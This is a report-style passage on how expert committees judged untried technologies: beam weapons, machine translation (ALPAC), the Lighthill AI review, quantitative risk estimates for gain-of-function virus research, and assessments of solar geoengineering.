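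No country is known to have fielded a beam weapon that could protect it from a large ballistic missile attack. The United States did put an iodine laser of about a megawatt, some 200 times the 1987 figure, into a Boeing 747, and the laser shot down a test missile in 2010. The Pentagon soon ended the programme, partly because the aircraft would have had to fly too close to its targets. The study's caution has held up, but this is a weak test because the group's estimate of how long it would take to learn enough to decide assumed that intensive research would continue, and after the Cold War much of the money went elsewhere.

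The time estimate was also the weakest part of the study. The Heritage Foundation complained in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that the group had not substantiated it, and Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel (1987) argued in *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* over whether it was too pessimistic. The gaps in the table are based on measurements of real machines, but the executive summary gives no calculation converting them into years. The estimate was also easy to misread. The headline of The Scientist's *APS* described Star Wars, the popular name for Reagan's scheme, as "A Decade or More Away", as if the group had forecast when the weapons would arrive.

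### Machine translation

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded machine translation research for about ten years, mostly in the hope of reading Russian science. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC published its report, *Language and Machines*, in 1966.

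The committee first asked whether anyone needed the technology. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in an average month. The Air Force had a computer translate Russian texts and then paid people to correct the results. This cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33. The Air Force's corrected translations took an average of 109 days per document.

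The machine translations were poor. In one test, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated the cells of various tissues as "cages of different fabrics". A public demonstration in 1954 had produced much better English, but from simple sentences that its organisers had selected.

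ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not claim the task was impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. Yngve believed that the machine would first have to understand the text, and that nobody could guess how soon researchers would learn to achieve this. The committee wanted the government to keep funding computer studies of language as basic science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year.

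Hutchins (1996), a historian of machine translation, agrees in *ALPAC* that the committee was right to be sceptical about the systems of its day, but faults its fairness and scope. Two of the four samples came from experimental prototypes, and nobody had updated the dictionaries for the article. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch and eight found it easier, but the main text of the committee's report emphasised the negative side. The committee also considered only the American government's need for Russian documents, ignoring businesses and other languages.

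Hutchins believes that the report ended substantial American funding for about two decades and convinced the public that machine translation had failed. He adds that the effect can be exaggerated, because several university projects had lost their funding or closed before 1966 and others continued into the 1970s. Writing in *Science* the year after the report, Nelson (1967) found only a few American projects left, including one at the CIA. Work in Europe and Japan continued.

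A different method brought a change in machine translation that ALPAC had not foreseen. Prószéky's *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* dates the change to the 1990s, when large collections of text became available. Programmers no longer had to write out grammar rules, because a computer could estimate from millions of translated sentences which words and phrases corresponded. Neural networks later improved greatly on this method. ALPAC had defined machine translation as turning a source text into a useful translation with no human help. General-purpose AI models now do this for scientific papers in many languages within seconds.

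ALPAC's forecast was correct for the next decade or two. More money for hand-written rules would probably not have changed that, since the later method needed text and computing power that did not exist in 1966. Pierce warned that small-scale experiments had been deceptive and that researchers would meet the real problems only "above a certain scale". The mistake was mainly made by readers who thought the report had ruled out machine translation forever, when it had only ruled it out for the near future.

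### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council received a growing number of applications for AI research in the early 1970s. Its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion and chose James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and called the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), a "highly personal view".

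Lighthill divided the field into three kinds of work. The first was advanced automation for practical purposes such as reading print, and the second was the use of computers to study the brain. He thought both had some respectable achievements. The third was the attempt to build robots and general problem-solving programs, which researchers justified as a bridge between the other two. He considered this a failure, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single subject.

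Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". Many programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so there are 1,225 (35²) ways to play the next two moves and about 1.8 billion ways to play the next six. A computer 1,000 times faster can therefore look only about two moves further ahead. Lighthill found that programs could cope with this only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, such as a formula for judging chess positions, and that this worked only in narrow fields. He concluded that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

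Most of this was a fair description of AI in 1972. The best chess programs played like good club players, and speech recognition research had produced little despite large sums spent on it. Lighthill also had reason to distrust the optimists. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence might arrive in the 1980s, or that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, and reported that most people studying the subject thought it unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems before then. No such system had been built by 2000, and neither of his correspondents' forecasts came true.

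Lighthill's record on particular tasks is mixed even within the 25 years he considered. By 1997, banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques, though he had described handwriting as "completely out of reach". Shops were selling software that transcribed continuous speech. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion that year, but largely as he had described, by combining fast search with human knowledge of what makes a good position.

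Lighthill went further when he suggested that the brain's ability to organise itself "may actually be unattainable through ingenious software developments". This was a claim about what software could ever achieve, and his only evidence for it was 25 years of disappointing results. The combinatorial explosion limits programs that search blindly, but a program that learns which possibilities are worth examining avoids most of the search. In 2017 AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human, without using a formula written by an expert.

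In late 2026, a single AI model can converse, transcribe speech, read handwriting and write software. Lighthill was also disappointed by progress in theorem proving, but AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and have since proved theorems that mathematicians had left open. He was partly right about why this took so long. Today's models depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, as he said successful programs must. But they learn it from text instead of having programmers enter it, and learning about so many subjects has made them more general, whereas he expected success to come from specialisation.

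The council published the survey in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), with comments from four other British researchers, including Donald Michie, who led robotics work at Edinburgh. The Stanford computer scientist McCarthy remarked in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had named many people he consulted but no specific papers. That is slightly unfair, because Lighthill discussed one doctoral thesis at length.

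Lighthill made no detailed recommendations about funding, but British support for AI still shrank. Serious work survived at only a few universities until the government launched a large computing programme in 1983. Lighthill had acknowledged that his forecast was awkward because he was writing for a body whose decisions would help determine whether it came true, at least in Britain.

### Sources of error and of success

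The worst forecasts treated the limits of existing parts as limits on the technology. Buckingham based his hypothetical aeroplane on an industrial turbine, and Lighthill judged general intelligence by programs that searched through lists of moves. The arithmetic was sound in both cases. An assessor can guard against this error by asking whether an obstacle follows from a law of nature or only from current methods. The 1940 committee came close to making this distinction when it referred to the weight of turbines "in its present state", but it still presented the aeroplane as barely feasible.

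Lighthill's remark about the brain shows another error, treating a long run of failures as evidence of a permanent limit. If 25 years of well-funded work has produced little, the next five years will probably not produce everything, but those failures are much weaker evidence against a method that nobody has tried. ALPAC handled this better because it separated the prospects of existing systems from the question of whether machine translation would ever be possible. But it admitted that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need, so its view of demand may have influenced its view of the technology.

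The better forecasts relied on quantities that scientists could measure or derive before the technology existed. The 1941 committees had nuclear data, and the General Advisory Committee could work out that more deuterium would mean a bigger explosion. The American bomb forecasts of 1941 and 1949 also specified how much effort they assumed and left open how engineers would solve the problem. A committee can't base a forecast on measurements that don't exist, and in 1972 no one had anything like a neutron measurement for general intelligence.

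### What a few famous cases can show

These cases are not a random sample. People remember the 1940 verdict on aircraft because jets were flying within months of it, and they remember ALPAC because machine translation eventually worked. A committee that correctly dismisses a hopeless idea is seldom remembered. Overly optimistic assessments also tend to be forgotten. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, which never flew, and few people now cite the experts who thought it feasible. A list of famous verdicts therefore probably makes official bodies look too pessimistic, and it cannot be used to estimate how likely the next verdict is to be wrong.

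Studies that score a whole list of forecasts avoid some of this bias. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that reviewers judged about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) found that forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were fairly accurate overall, but that accuracy differed markedly between information technology and technologies meant to have physical effects.

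These results suggest that forecasting over 20 or 30 years is not hopeless, and that accuracy depends heavily on the field. They are less useful for judging a committee's verdict on an untried technology, because Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they expected to arrive, whereas Congress and the Navy asked about ideas whose feasibility was in dispute. A correct forecast that a device will exist by 2000 is also not evidence of how powerful its successors could become.

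## How the risk of gain-of-function research was estimated without accident data

By 2014 it was clear that a laboratory could make a dangerous virus more contagious. The US government wanted to know how likely such work was to start a pandemic, and how many people would die if it did. Nobody had recorded a laboratory infection with one of these altered viruses, so there was no accident rate to base an estimate on.

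### The funding pause

Several federal laboratories had safety failures in the summer of 2014. None involved gain-of-function experiments, but the failures revived the argument about that research. In October the White House paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) wrote in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that about 18 NIH projects possibly fell under the pause.

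The government also wanted its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, to recommend how officials should judge individual proposals. The contractor, Gryphon Scientific, presented its risk assessment to the board in January 2016, and the board finalized its own recommendations that May.

### From a laboratory accident to a pandemic

Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, summarised the work of the Gryphon team, which he led. The team treated the risk of an accident as a product:

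risk = (probability of an infection outside containment) × (probability that the outbreak escapes local control) × (consequences of a global outbreak)

The team estimated the first term with fault trees, a tool from engineering. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, such as an infected worker, and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of two independent failures if both must happen, and adds them if either is enough and both are rare. Suppose a worker has one spill a year, wears a respirator incorrectly one time in 50, and catches the virus in one in 20 of the resulting exposures. That path leads to one infection in 1,000 worker-years. If torn gloves cause another one in 4,000, the total is one in 800.

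The team took its inputs from published papers and filled the gaps by interviewing laboratory staff, safety officers and public health workers, a less rigorous approach than formally combining experts' probabilities. Many inputs were ranges, so the team repeatedly ran the calculation with random values from those ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo analysis, and reported the interval that contained the middle 90% of the results.

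The second term came from a branching process, which follows the virus from person to person and has each case infect a random number of others. A chain of infections can die out by chance even if the average case infects more than one person. Suppose each case infects two people with probability 60% and otherwise nobody, so the average is 1.2. Let q be the probability that a chain starting with one person dies out. Then q = 0.4 + 0.6q², because the chain either ends at once or splits into two chains that must both end. The relevant solution is q = 2/3. If each case instead infects ten people with probability 12% and otherwise nobody, the average is still 1.2, but the chain dies out about 96% of the time. SARS and MERS spread unevenly like this, so in Gryphon's model most single infections with these viruses spread no further.

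The team used SEIR models to model worldwide spread. These divide a population into people who are susceptible, exposed but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered, and calculate how many move between the groups over time.

Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reviewed Gryphon Scientific's figures for seasonal influenza in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report* (2015). As Klotz reported them, about 2% of laboratory infections would lead to a local outbreak, and about 20% of those outbreaks would lead to a pandemic. Together, these figures imply a 0.4% chance that a laboratory infection leads to a pandemic, or one pandemic for every 250 infections.

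### Why Gryphon reported ratios

Gryphon's client had asked for the absolute risk of an accident. The team thought it had enough evidence to model what happens after someone is infected, but it could not estimate how often infections occur. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, attributed this to missing data, especially on human error, which they considered the main source of laboratory risk. In one scenario, an exhaust fan was about 30 times less likely to fail than a worker was to respond wrongly to the alarm. Yet they found only one set of measurements of human error from biological workplaces, which covered animal bites. For other mistakes, they used rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

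The United States had no comprehensive system for reporting incidents or near misses in high-containment laboratories, and nobody knew how many such laboratories were operating. However, laboratories had to report releases of the most tightly regulated pathogens. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) counts 639 such reports between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of them involved an infected worker, and none of those workers passed the infection on.

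Using a ratio avoids part of this problem. Let f be the unknown number of accidents a year, and let a and b be the expected harm per accident with an altered virus and with its natural parent. The two risks are f × a and f × b, so their ratio is a/b whatever the value of f. In later slides with the same title, Casagrande (2016) wrote that working with relative risk had "cancelled out" much of the uncertainty. But f cancels completely only if people make the same mistakes equally often with both viruses, and staff may well take more care with the virus they fear more.

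The team also compared viruses by the probability that work with each one causes an infection. The table gives these probabilities relative to work with seasonal influenza. BSL stands for biosafety level, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Virus | Laboratory | Relative probability of an infection | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal influenza | BSL-2 | 1 (by definition) | – |
| Avian influenza (mostly infections of birds) | BSL-3 | 0.43 | 0.21–0.90 |
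| Pandemic influenza | BSL-3 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.15 |
| SARS | BSL-3 | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 |
| MERS | BSL-3 | 0.01 | 0.006–0.02 |

These numbers leave out how deadly each virus is and how far it would spread, so they do not rank the viruses by danger. They also depend on each laboratory's precautions. People who work with seasonal influenza are more likely to catch it partly because they have less protective equipment.

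The ratio for SARS is uncertain by a factor of two, but the absolute risk is uncertain by a factor of at least 1,000 if nobody knows whether a seasonal influenza laboratory has an infection once in ten years or once in 10,000 years. At a ratio of 0.03, a SARS laboratory would have one about every 330 years or about every 330,000 years. Over 50 years, the expected number of infections across 20 such laboratories would be three in the first case and 0.003 in the second.

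### Rival estimates of the absolute risk

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked on health security in Baltimore, had already published absolute estimates of the risk. They supported the pause and offered their estimates as an illustration that a fuller assessment could improve on. They started with four infections in BSL-3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory-year. They then used simulations and simple models to estimate a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak of a transmissible influenza virus. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

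Lipsitch and Inglesby then assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. These inputs imply 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although the article printed 2 million to 1.4 billion. They estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work. They acknowledged that this estimate might be too high, for instance because many of these laboratories have extra safeguards, or too low, because other countries may have weaker standards.

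Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam had made one of the altered bird flu viruses. Fouchier started from the same US accident records in his January 2015 paper, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, and concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. If both estimates assume a 60% chance of onward spread before any safeguards, they differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks this gap into the steps that produce it.

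| Fouchier's adjustment | Lowers the risk by | Objection from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, of which there were none | at least 4 times | Too few laboratory-years to show a low rate |
| Count accidents per authorised worker, with ten workers in his laboratory | about 3.4 times | Many authorised people spend little time in the laboratory |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
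| Vaccinated staff | about 3 times | The accident rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | The accident rate already reflects prompt treatment too |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 times | Closer to 5 to 8 times, and only if someone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 times | Works only if someone notices the exposure |
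| Viruses adapted to ferrets spread less well in people | 2 times | Uncertain, and contrary to the stated purpose of the experiments |

Fouchier was right that none of the reported infections involved a virus. But Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) pointed out in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* that no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% a year, almost as high as their original estimate of 0.2%.

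Most of the gap comes from the safeguards, several of which can fail together. Suppose quarantine cuts onward spread 100-fold when someone notices the exposure, but one exposure in ten goes unnoticed. The average reduction is then only about ninefold. In three real incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent out dangerous material they believed was harmless, so precautions in the original laboratory could not protect the recipients. According to the minutes in NSABB (2016), Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech warned at the board's January meeting that treating linked events as independent in Gryphon's models could make the risk look larger or smaller than it is.

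Fouchier still had a good argument against using a national average. A laboratory with sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff is probably safer than a typical one, but the question is how much safer. *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time* (Klotz, 2015) contrasted Fouchier's figure of one infection in a million laboratory-years with the two in a thousand from CDC statistics. In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015), Fouchier answered that Klotz had not justified any particular adjustment for the safety measures, and called doing so "the key challenge in this debate". But Fouchier had earlier conceded that nobody had exact figures for how well each measure works. His tenfold reduction for cabinets and training was an assumption, and so was much of the rest of his calculation. His estimate of "less than once in 33 billion years"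 is therefore far more precise than the evidence allows.

Gryphon also made a tentative absolute estimate. The team knew of no infections at about 100 influenza laboratories over 20 years. It calculated that if three infections had gone unreported, the laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Klotz used those three hypothetical infections to estimate the risk from altered bird flu. Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a 0.15% chance per laboratory per year. He assumed that a bird flu laboratory would be as careful as a SARS laboratory, so he multiplied the 0.15% by 0.03, and then by Gryphon's 0.4% chance that an infection leads to a pandemic. This gave one pandemic in about 5.6 million laboratory-years. If the virus infected a quarter of the world and killed 5% of those infected, about 90 million people would die, which works out to 16.4 expected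 deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects expected to kill 16 people a year.

Klotz used an infection rate about 40 times lower than the 0.2% in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, and a chance of onward spread at least 12 times lower. He thought Gryphon's 0.4% chance of onward spread was about 50 times too low, because one infected researcher could start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak first. A chance 50 times higher would raise the estimated toll to 820 deaths a year. However, Gryphon included the local outbreak step because laboratories monitor and isolate exposed staff, which makes an infected worker less likely than another member of the public to start an outbreak.

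Gryphon had emphasised ratios, but readers continued to take absolute numbers from its report. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) took from it a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that US research would cause an accidental pandemic. The paper doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four for research in other countries, giving 0.016% to 0.8%. These numbers still depend on the infection rate that Gryphon could not measure.

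### What the ratios left unsettled

A ratio also depends on its baseline. Gryphon's summary for pandemic influenza compared altered viruses with the 1918 strain, which killed tens of millions of people. Few changes could make such a virus much worse, so most altered strains looked no more dangerous than the baseline. Gryphon chose this baseline because the government still allowed work on the natural 1918 virus, which it took as a rough guide to the highest acceptable risk. Inglesby objected at the January meeting that the 1918 virus should not set that limit.

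The team later found that the 1918 strain was not the riskiest natural strain, because the 2009 influenza pandemic had left many people with some protection against it. Casagrande proposed a strain from another pandemic as a new comparator, which changed some of the ratios. He admitted that any choice of strain was arbitrary. He thought reviewers needed an agreed limit on the riskiest work that each type of laboratory could do.

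Without such a limit, the government could not use the ratios to answer its main question. Casagrande described one kind of change to a seasonal influenza strain that made an outbreak two to three times as likely to escape control and ten times as deadly worldwide. The risk therefore rose 20- to 30-fold, a good reason to demand stronger precautions than for the natural strain. But a thirtyfold increase in a tiny risk may be acceptable even when a twofold increase in a large one is not. He asked whether it made sense to refuse funding for the altered virus while scientists down the hall worked on a natural virus that posed a greater risk.

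Ritterson and Casagrande thought their inability to provide absolute numbers had distracted from the policy debate, because it left open what level of risk was acceptable. Better accident data would have helped but would not settle that question alone. Two officials could agree that an experiment has a one in a million chance of starting a pandemic and still disagree about whether to fund it. Casagrande acknowledged in his slides that without agreed benchmarks, nobody could properly interpret either absolute or relative risk figures.

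The board had similar reservations. The 6 May draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) praised the study as thorough but treated twofold differences in risk as probably within the margin of error. It regarded increases of five to ten times or more as substantial, unless the starting risk was very small. It also noted that Gryphon had not quantified the benefits, so nobody could subtract them from the risks. The interviews on benefits may have over-represented supporters of the research. When David Relman of Stanford asked about scientists who use only alternative methods, a Gryphon researcher said that few had responded to interview requests.

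Gryphon had no rate for deliberate misuse and no credible way to estimate one. Instead, it calculated that if someone secretly infected a member of the public only once every 50 to 200 years, this would pose as much risk as accidents. Officials can then consider whether they are confident that attacks are rarer than this. The calculation does not require a probability for such an attack, but it still relies on a historical rate of accidental infections.

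### The "minimal chance" of a coronavirus pandemic

In its January slides, Gryphon concluded that a global pandemic from the natural SARS and MERS viruses had "a minimal chance of occurring" because these viruses did not spread well enough between people and public health measures could contain them. Gryphon did not quantify "minimal". It added that a more transmissible version of either virus could pose a significantly greater risk.

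Less than four years later, in 2019, a new coronavirus appeared and caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The finding concerned two other viruses, so the pandemic did not refute it. SARS has not caused a pandemic, even though it has infected laboratory workers several times. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) lists laboratory-associated outbreaks in Singapore and Taiwan in 2003 and in Beijing in 2004. People with SARS usually become infectious after they fall ill, which gives health workers time to isolate them. The new virus also spread from people who had no symptoms, so isolating the sick was much less effective.

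The pandemic showed that it would have been dangerous to apply the finding to coronaviruses in general. The government had limited the assessment to influenza, SARS and MERS. Casagrande called this restriction one of the study's main difficulties, because altered forms of other pathogens could pose similar risks. An official trying to learn whether the next pandemic might come from a coronavirus would have needed a different study that included viruses nobody had yet identified.

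Covid-19 also gives some reason to think the study overestimated public health measures. In Gryphon's model, natural SARS could kill about as many people as a more contagious version if it escaped local control and countries failed to keep up their precautions. The low risk estimated for natural SARS therefore depended heavily on stopping outbreaks early. Klotz had objected in 2015 that poor countries might not manage this, and cited the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2020 many rich countries also failed to contain Covid-19. But the virus that causes it is harder to contain than SARS, so we can't infer from their failure how often they would fail to contain SARS.

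### From the board's advice to the 2026 policy

The board recommended extra oversight for only a small share of gain-of-function research, which was work that could produce a highly virulent and highly transmissible pathogen likely capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread". Experts from several fields would review each such proposal before the government funded it. The board thought some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risks, but it set no maximum probability of a pandemic. Such a limit would have been very hard to apply, given what Gryphon had been able to measure.

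The board also suggested that the government consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande supported this and wanted the system to include near misses, as aviation's reporting systems do, because serious accidents often begin with common mistakes. They proposed spending $5 million a year on research and tracking, about 0.1% of the budget of the main federal institute for infectious diseases. The White House guidance of January 2017 did not adopt the database proposal.

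In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework based on that guidance, and NIH lifted the funding pause. Under the framework, a group of federal officials reviewed proposals for research that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. They had to judge whether the benefits to society justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The framework gave them no numerical standard to apply, and they reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years.

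The board revisited the definition in 2023 and found it too narrow. It recommended including pathogens that were moderately transmissible or virulent, not just highly so, and ending blanket exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. A virus that spreads very easily but kills fewer than 1% of those it infects could have fallen outside the earlier wording and still caused millions of deaths. The board could make this correction without new accident data, because a low fatality rate multiplied by a very large number of infections can still produce a large death toll.

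The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024. It would require research institutions to identify risky projects themselves and send the most worrying ones to the funding agency for review. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order the day before. The order directed agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and to end support for such work in countries of concern, such as China and Iran. It also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy.

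The new 2026 policy bans such funding, so officials no longer need to estimate how likely each of these experiments is to start a pandemic. They still have to decide which experiments are dangerous enough to ban and estimate how much useful knowledge the country loses by stopping them, and Gryphon could not put a number on either.

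## How geoengineering has been assessed before any deployment

Better accident records would have narrowed the risk estimates for gain-of-function research, but an experiment large enough to supply the missing data on solar geoengineering would be almost the same as deploying it.

The effects also depend on choices that nobody has made yet. Particles that reflect sunlight stay in the stratosphere for only a year or so, so someone would have to keep replacing them. Whoever did this would choose where to release them, how much cooling to aim for and when to stop. Depending on those choices, the same particles could relieve a drought in one region or cause one in another.

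Volcanoes provide some evidence about the effects of spraying particles into the stratosphere. According to the National Research Council's *Climate Intervention* (2015), the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 put 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.3°C for three years. But an eruption is a single burst, and steady spraying may have different effects. Small outdoor releases can show how particles form and clump together, but they can't show how a million times as many particles would affect the monsoon.

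The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) explains that rainfall varies so much from year to year that a test with a detectable effect on it would have to alter sunlight over at least a hemisphere for decades. Suppose a region's annual rainfall has a standard deviation of s, and solar geoengineering changes the average by d. A common rule is to accept a difference as real if it is at least twice its standard error. Comparing n years before the change with n years after it then requires n = 8(s/d)². If s is 10% of the average and d is 5%, n is 32 years. A trial one-tenth as strong would need 3,200 years. Even these figures assume that nothing else changes the rainfall in the meantime, but greenhouse warming certainly would.

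### The Royal Society's ratings of 2009

The Royal Society gave twelve academics in science, economics, law and social science a year to compare the proposed methods of geoengineering, including both those that remove carbon dioxide from the air and those that reflect sunlight. Their report, *Geoengineering the Climate* (2009), scored each method from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) on four criteria.

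Effectiveness meant how much a method could do and how sound its scientific basis was. Affordability covered the cost of deploying and running it for a given effect. Timeliness combined how ready it was with how fast it would work. Safety covered predictability, side effects and what could go wrong on a large scale. Two of the methods had nearly opposite strengths.

| Method | Effectiveness | Affordability | Timeliness | Safety |
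|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles in the stratosphere | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from the air | 4 | about 2 | 2 | 5 |

Rating methods on several criteria lets a body compare different methods without converting everything into money or lives. It also shows where a method is weak, which a single score would hide. But someone has to decide how much each criterion matters before the ratings can be used to rank the methods. With equal weights, the particles average 3.5 and air capture 3.25. If safety counts double, air capture leads by 3.6 to 3.2. The Royal Society recommended carbon removal over reflecting sunlight, partly because removal deals with the cause of warming. This was a reasonable judgement, but it did not follow from the scores alone.

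The chart of the scores had error bars that were not calculated from data. They were added so that nobody would mistake the size of the symbols for a measure of precision. According to the caption, the bars should have been larger, but that would have cluttered the chart. Scientists normally take error bars to show a calculated range, for example one that has a 95% chance of including the true value, so a reader who missed the caption could easily have placed too much confidence in the scores.

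A single safety score also has to cover every way of using a method. The safety score of 2 for stratospheric particles applied to both a careful international programme and one country acting alone, though the two could have very different results.

### Cooling, cost and time

Later assessments replaced the scores with physical quantities where they could. The most reliable estimates are of average cooling. In its Fifth Assessment Report (2013), the IPCC had medium confidence that particles in the stratosphere could offset the heating from roughly a doubling of carbon dioxide. The National Research Council committee estimated in 2015 that this would take tens of millions of tons of particle-forming gas and that cooling would begin within a year.

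The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing on the science for policymakers, calculated that about 1°C of sustained cooling would need roughly as much sulphur dioxide every year as the Pinatubo eruption released. The eruption itself cooled the planet by much less because its particles were gone before the oceans could respond fully. Recent estimates of the sulphur dioxide needed for a given cooling still differ by more than a factor of two.

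The 2015 committee also reported estimates that spraying enough particles to offset the heating from carbon dioxide would cost at most a tenth as much as decarbonising the world economy. The estimates left out monitoring and compensation for damage, but the committee still thought the price was low enough that governments would decide mainly on benefits and risks. The low price is also a concern because a single country might be able to afford the spraying.

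Estimates are much less certain for other methods. Spraying sea salt into low clouds over the ocean can make them brighter, as the trails behind ships show, but the National Academies found large uncertainty about where this would work and by how much. Thinning high clouds is meant to let more heat escape, but the few existing model runs gave conflicting results, and the 2021 committee called the method's effectiveness unknown.

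The Royal Society's 2025 report went furthest beyond the earlier reports on timescales. It found that holding warming to 1.5°C might require more than 100 years of spraying, even for what advocates often describe as a temporary measure to "shave the peak" off warming while emissions fall. Instruments could detect the particles within days and their effect on the planet's energy balance in about a year, but scientists might need decades to confirm a change in surface temperature. A government could therefore be well into the programme before anyone knew with confidence how effective it was.

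### Comparing the risks

An official considering deployment would most want to know whether a warmer world with solar geoengineering is more dangerous than one without it. None of these bodies gave a numerical answer. The IPCC stated in its 2013 summary that "limited evidence precludes a comprehensive quantitative assessment". The National Research Council committee found it impossible to reliably quantify the relative risks for the planet as a whole, let alone for particular regions.

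The National Academies' 2021 committee noted that comparing the risks with and without geoengineering requires a probability and a magnitude for each important harm in both cases. It doubted that research alone could provide these estimates. Large uncertainties would probably remain until someone had deployed the technology and observed it for decades. Some might even grow, because researchers have so far modelled only a modest range of futures and would find new problems as they modelled others. Experts could estimate the probabilities using their judgement, but the committee expected this to bring more subjectivity and disagreement.

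The committees drew different conclusions from the same lack of numbers. The 2015 committee said that nobody should deploy the technology at a climate-altering scale "at this time", and that sustained use without also cutting emissions or removing carbon dioxide would be "irrational and irresponsible". The 2021 committee took no position on eventual deployment and concentrated on how to organise research. Its chairman, Chris Field, said that "we simply don't have the information" for a mature decision (Schwarber, 2021, *Academies Panel Proposes Cautious Geoengineering Research Initiative*).

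The IPCC's Sixth Assessment (2021–22) found that solar geoengineering would introduce new risks that scientists do not understand well. It also concluded that the technology could at best supplement efforts to reach net-zero emissions, a view the Royal Society endorsed in 2025. That conclusion is close to policy advice, which the IPCC tries not to give, but it mostly follows from the physics, because reflecting sunlight does not stop carbon dioxide from building up or making the oceans more acidic.

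In December 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers went further and proposed an EU-wide moratorium on using the technology to offset warming. They also proposed international negotiations to keep others from deploying it in the foreseeable future. The Commission had asked them how to deal with both research and possible deployment, so they had to recommend something. They treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason to hold off, and did not calculate that deployment would do more harm than good. They recommended reviewing the evidence every five to ten years.

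In 2025, the Royal Society declined to judge even whether more research on solar geoengineering should go ahead. It said that policymakers might one day see the technology as the less bad of two bad options, and that comparing the two was still very difficult. It left engineering feasibility, public opinion and ethics to a fuller international assessment.

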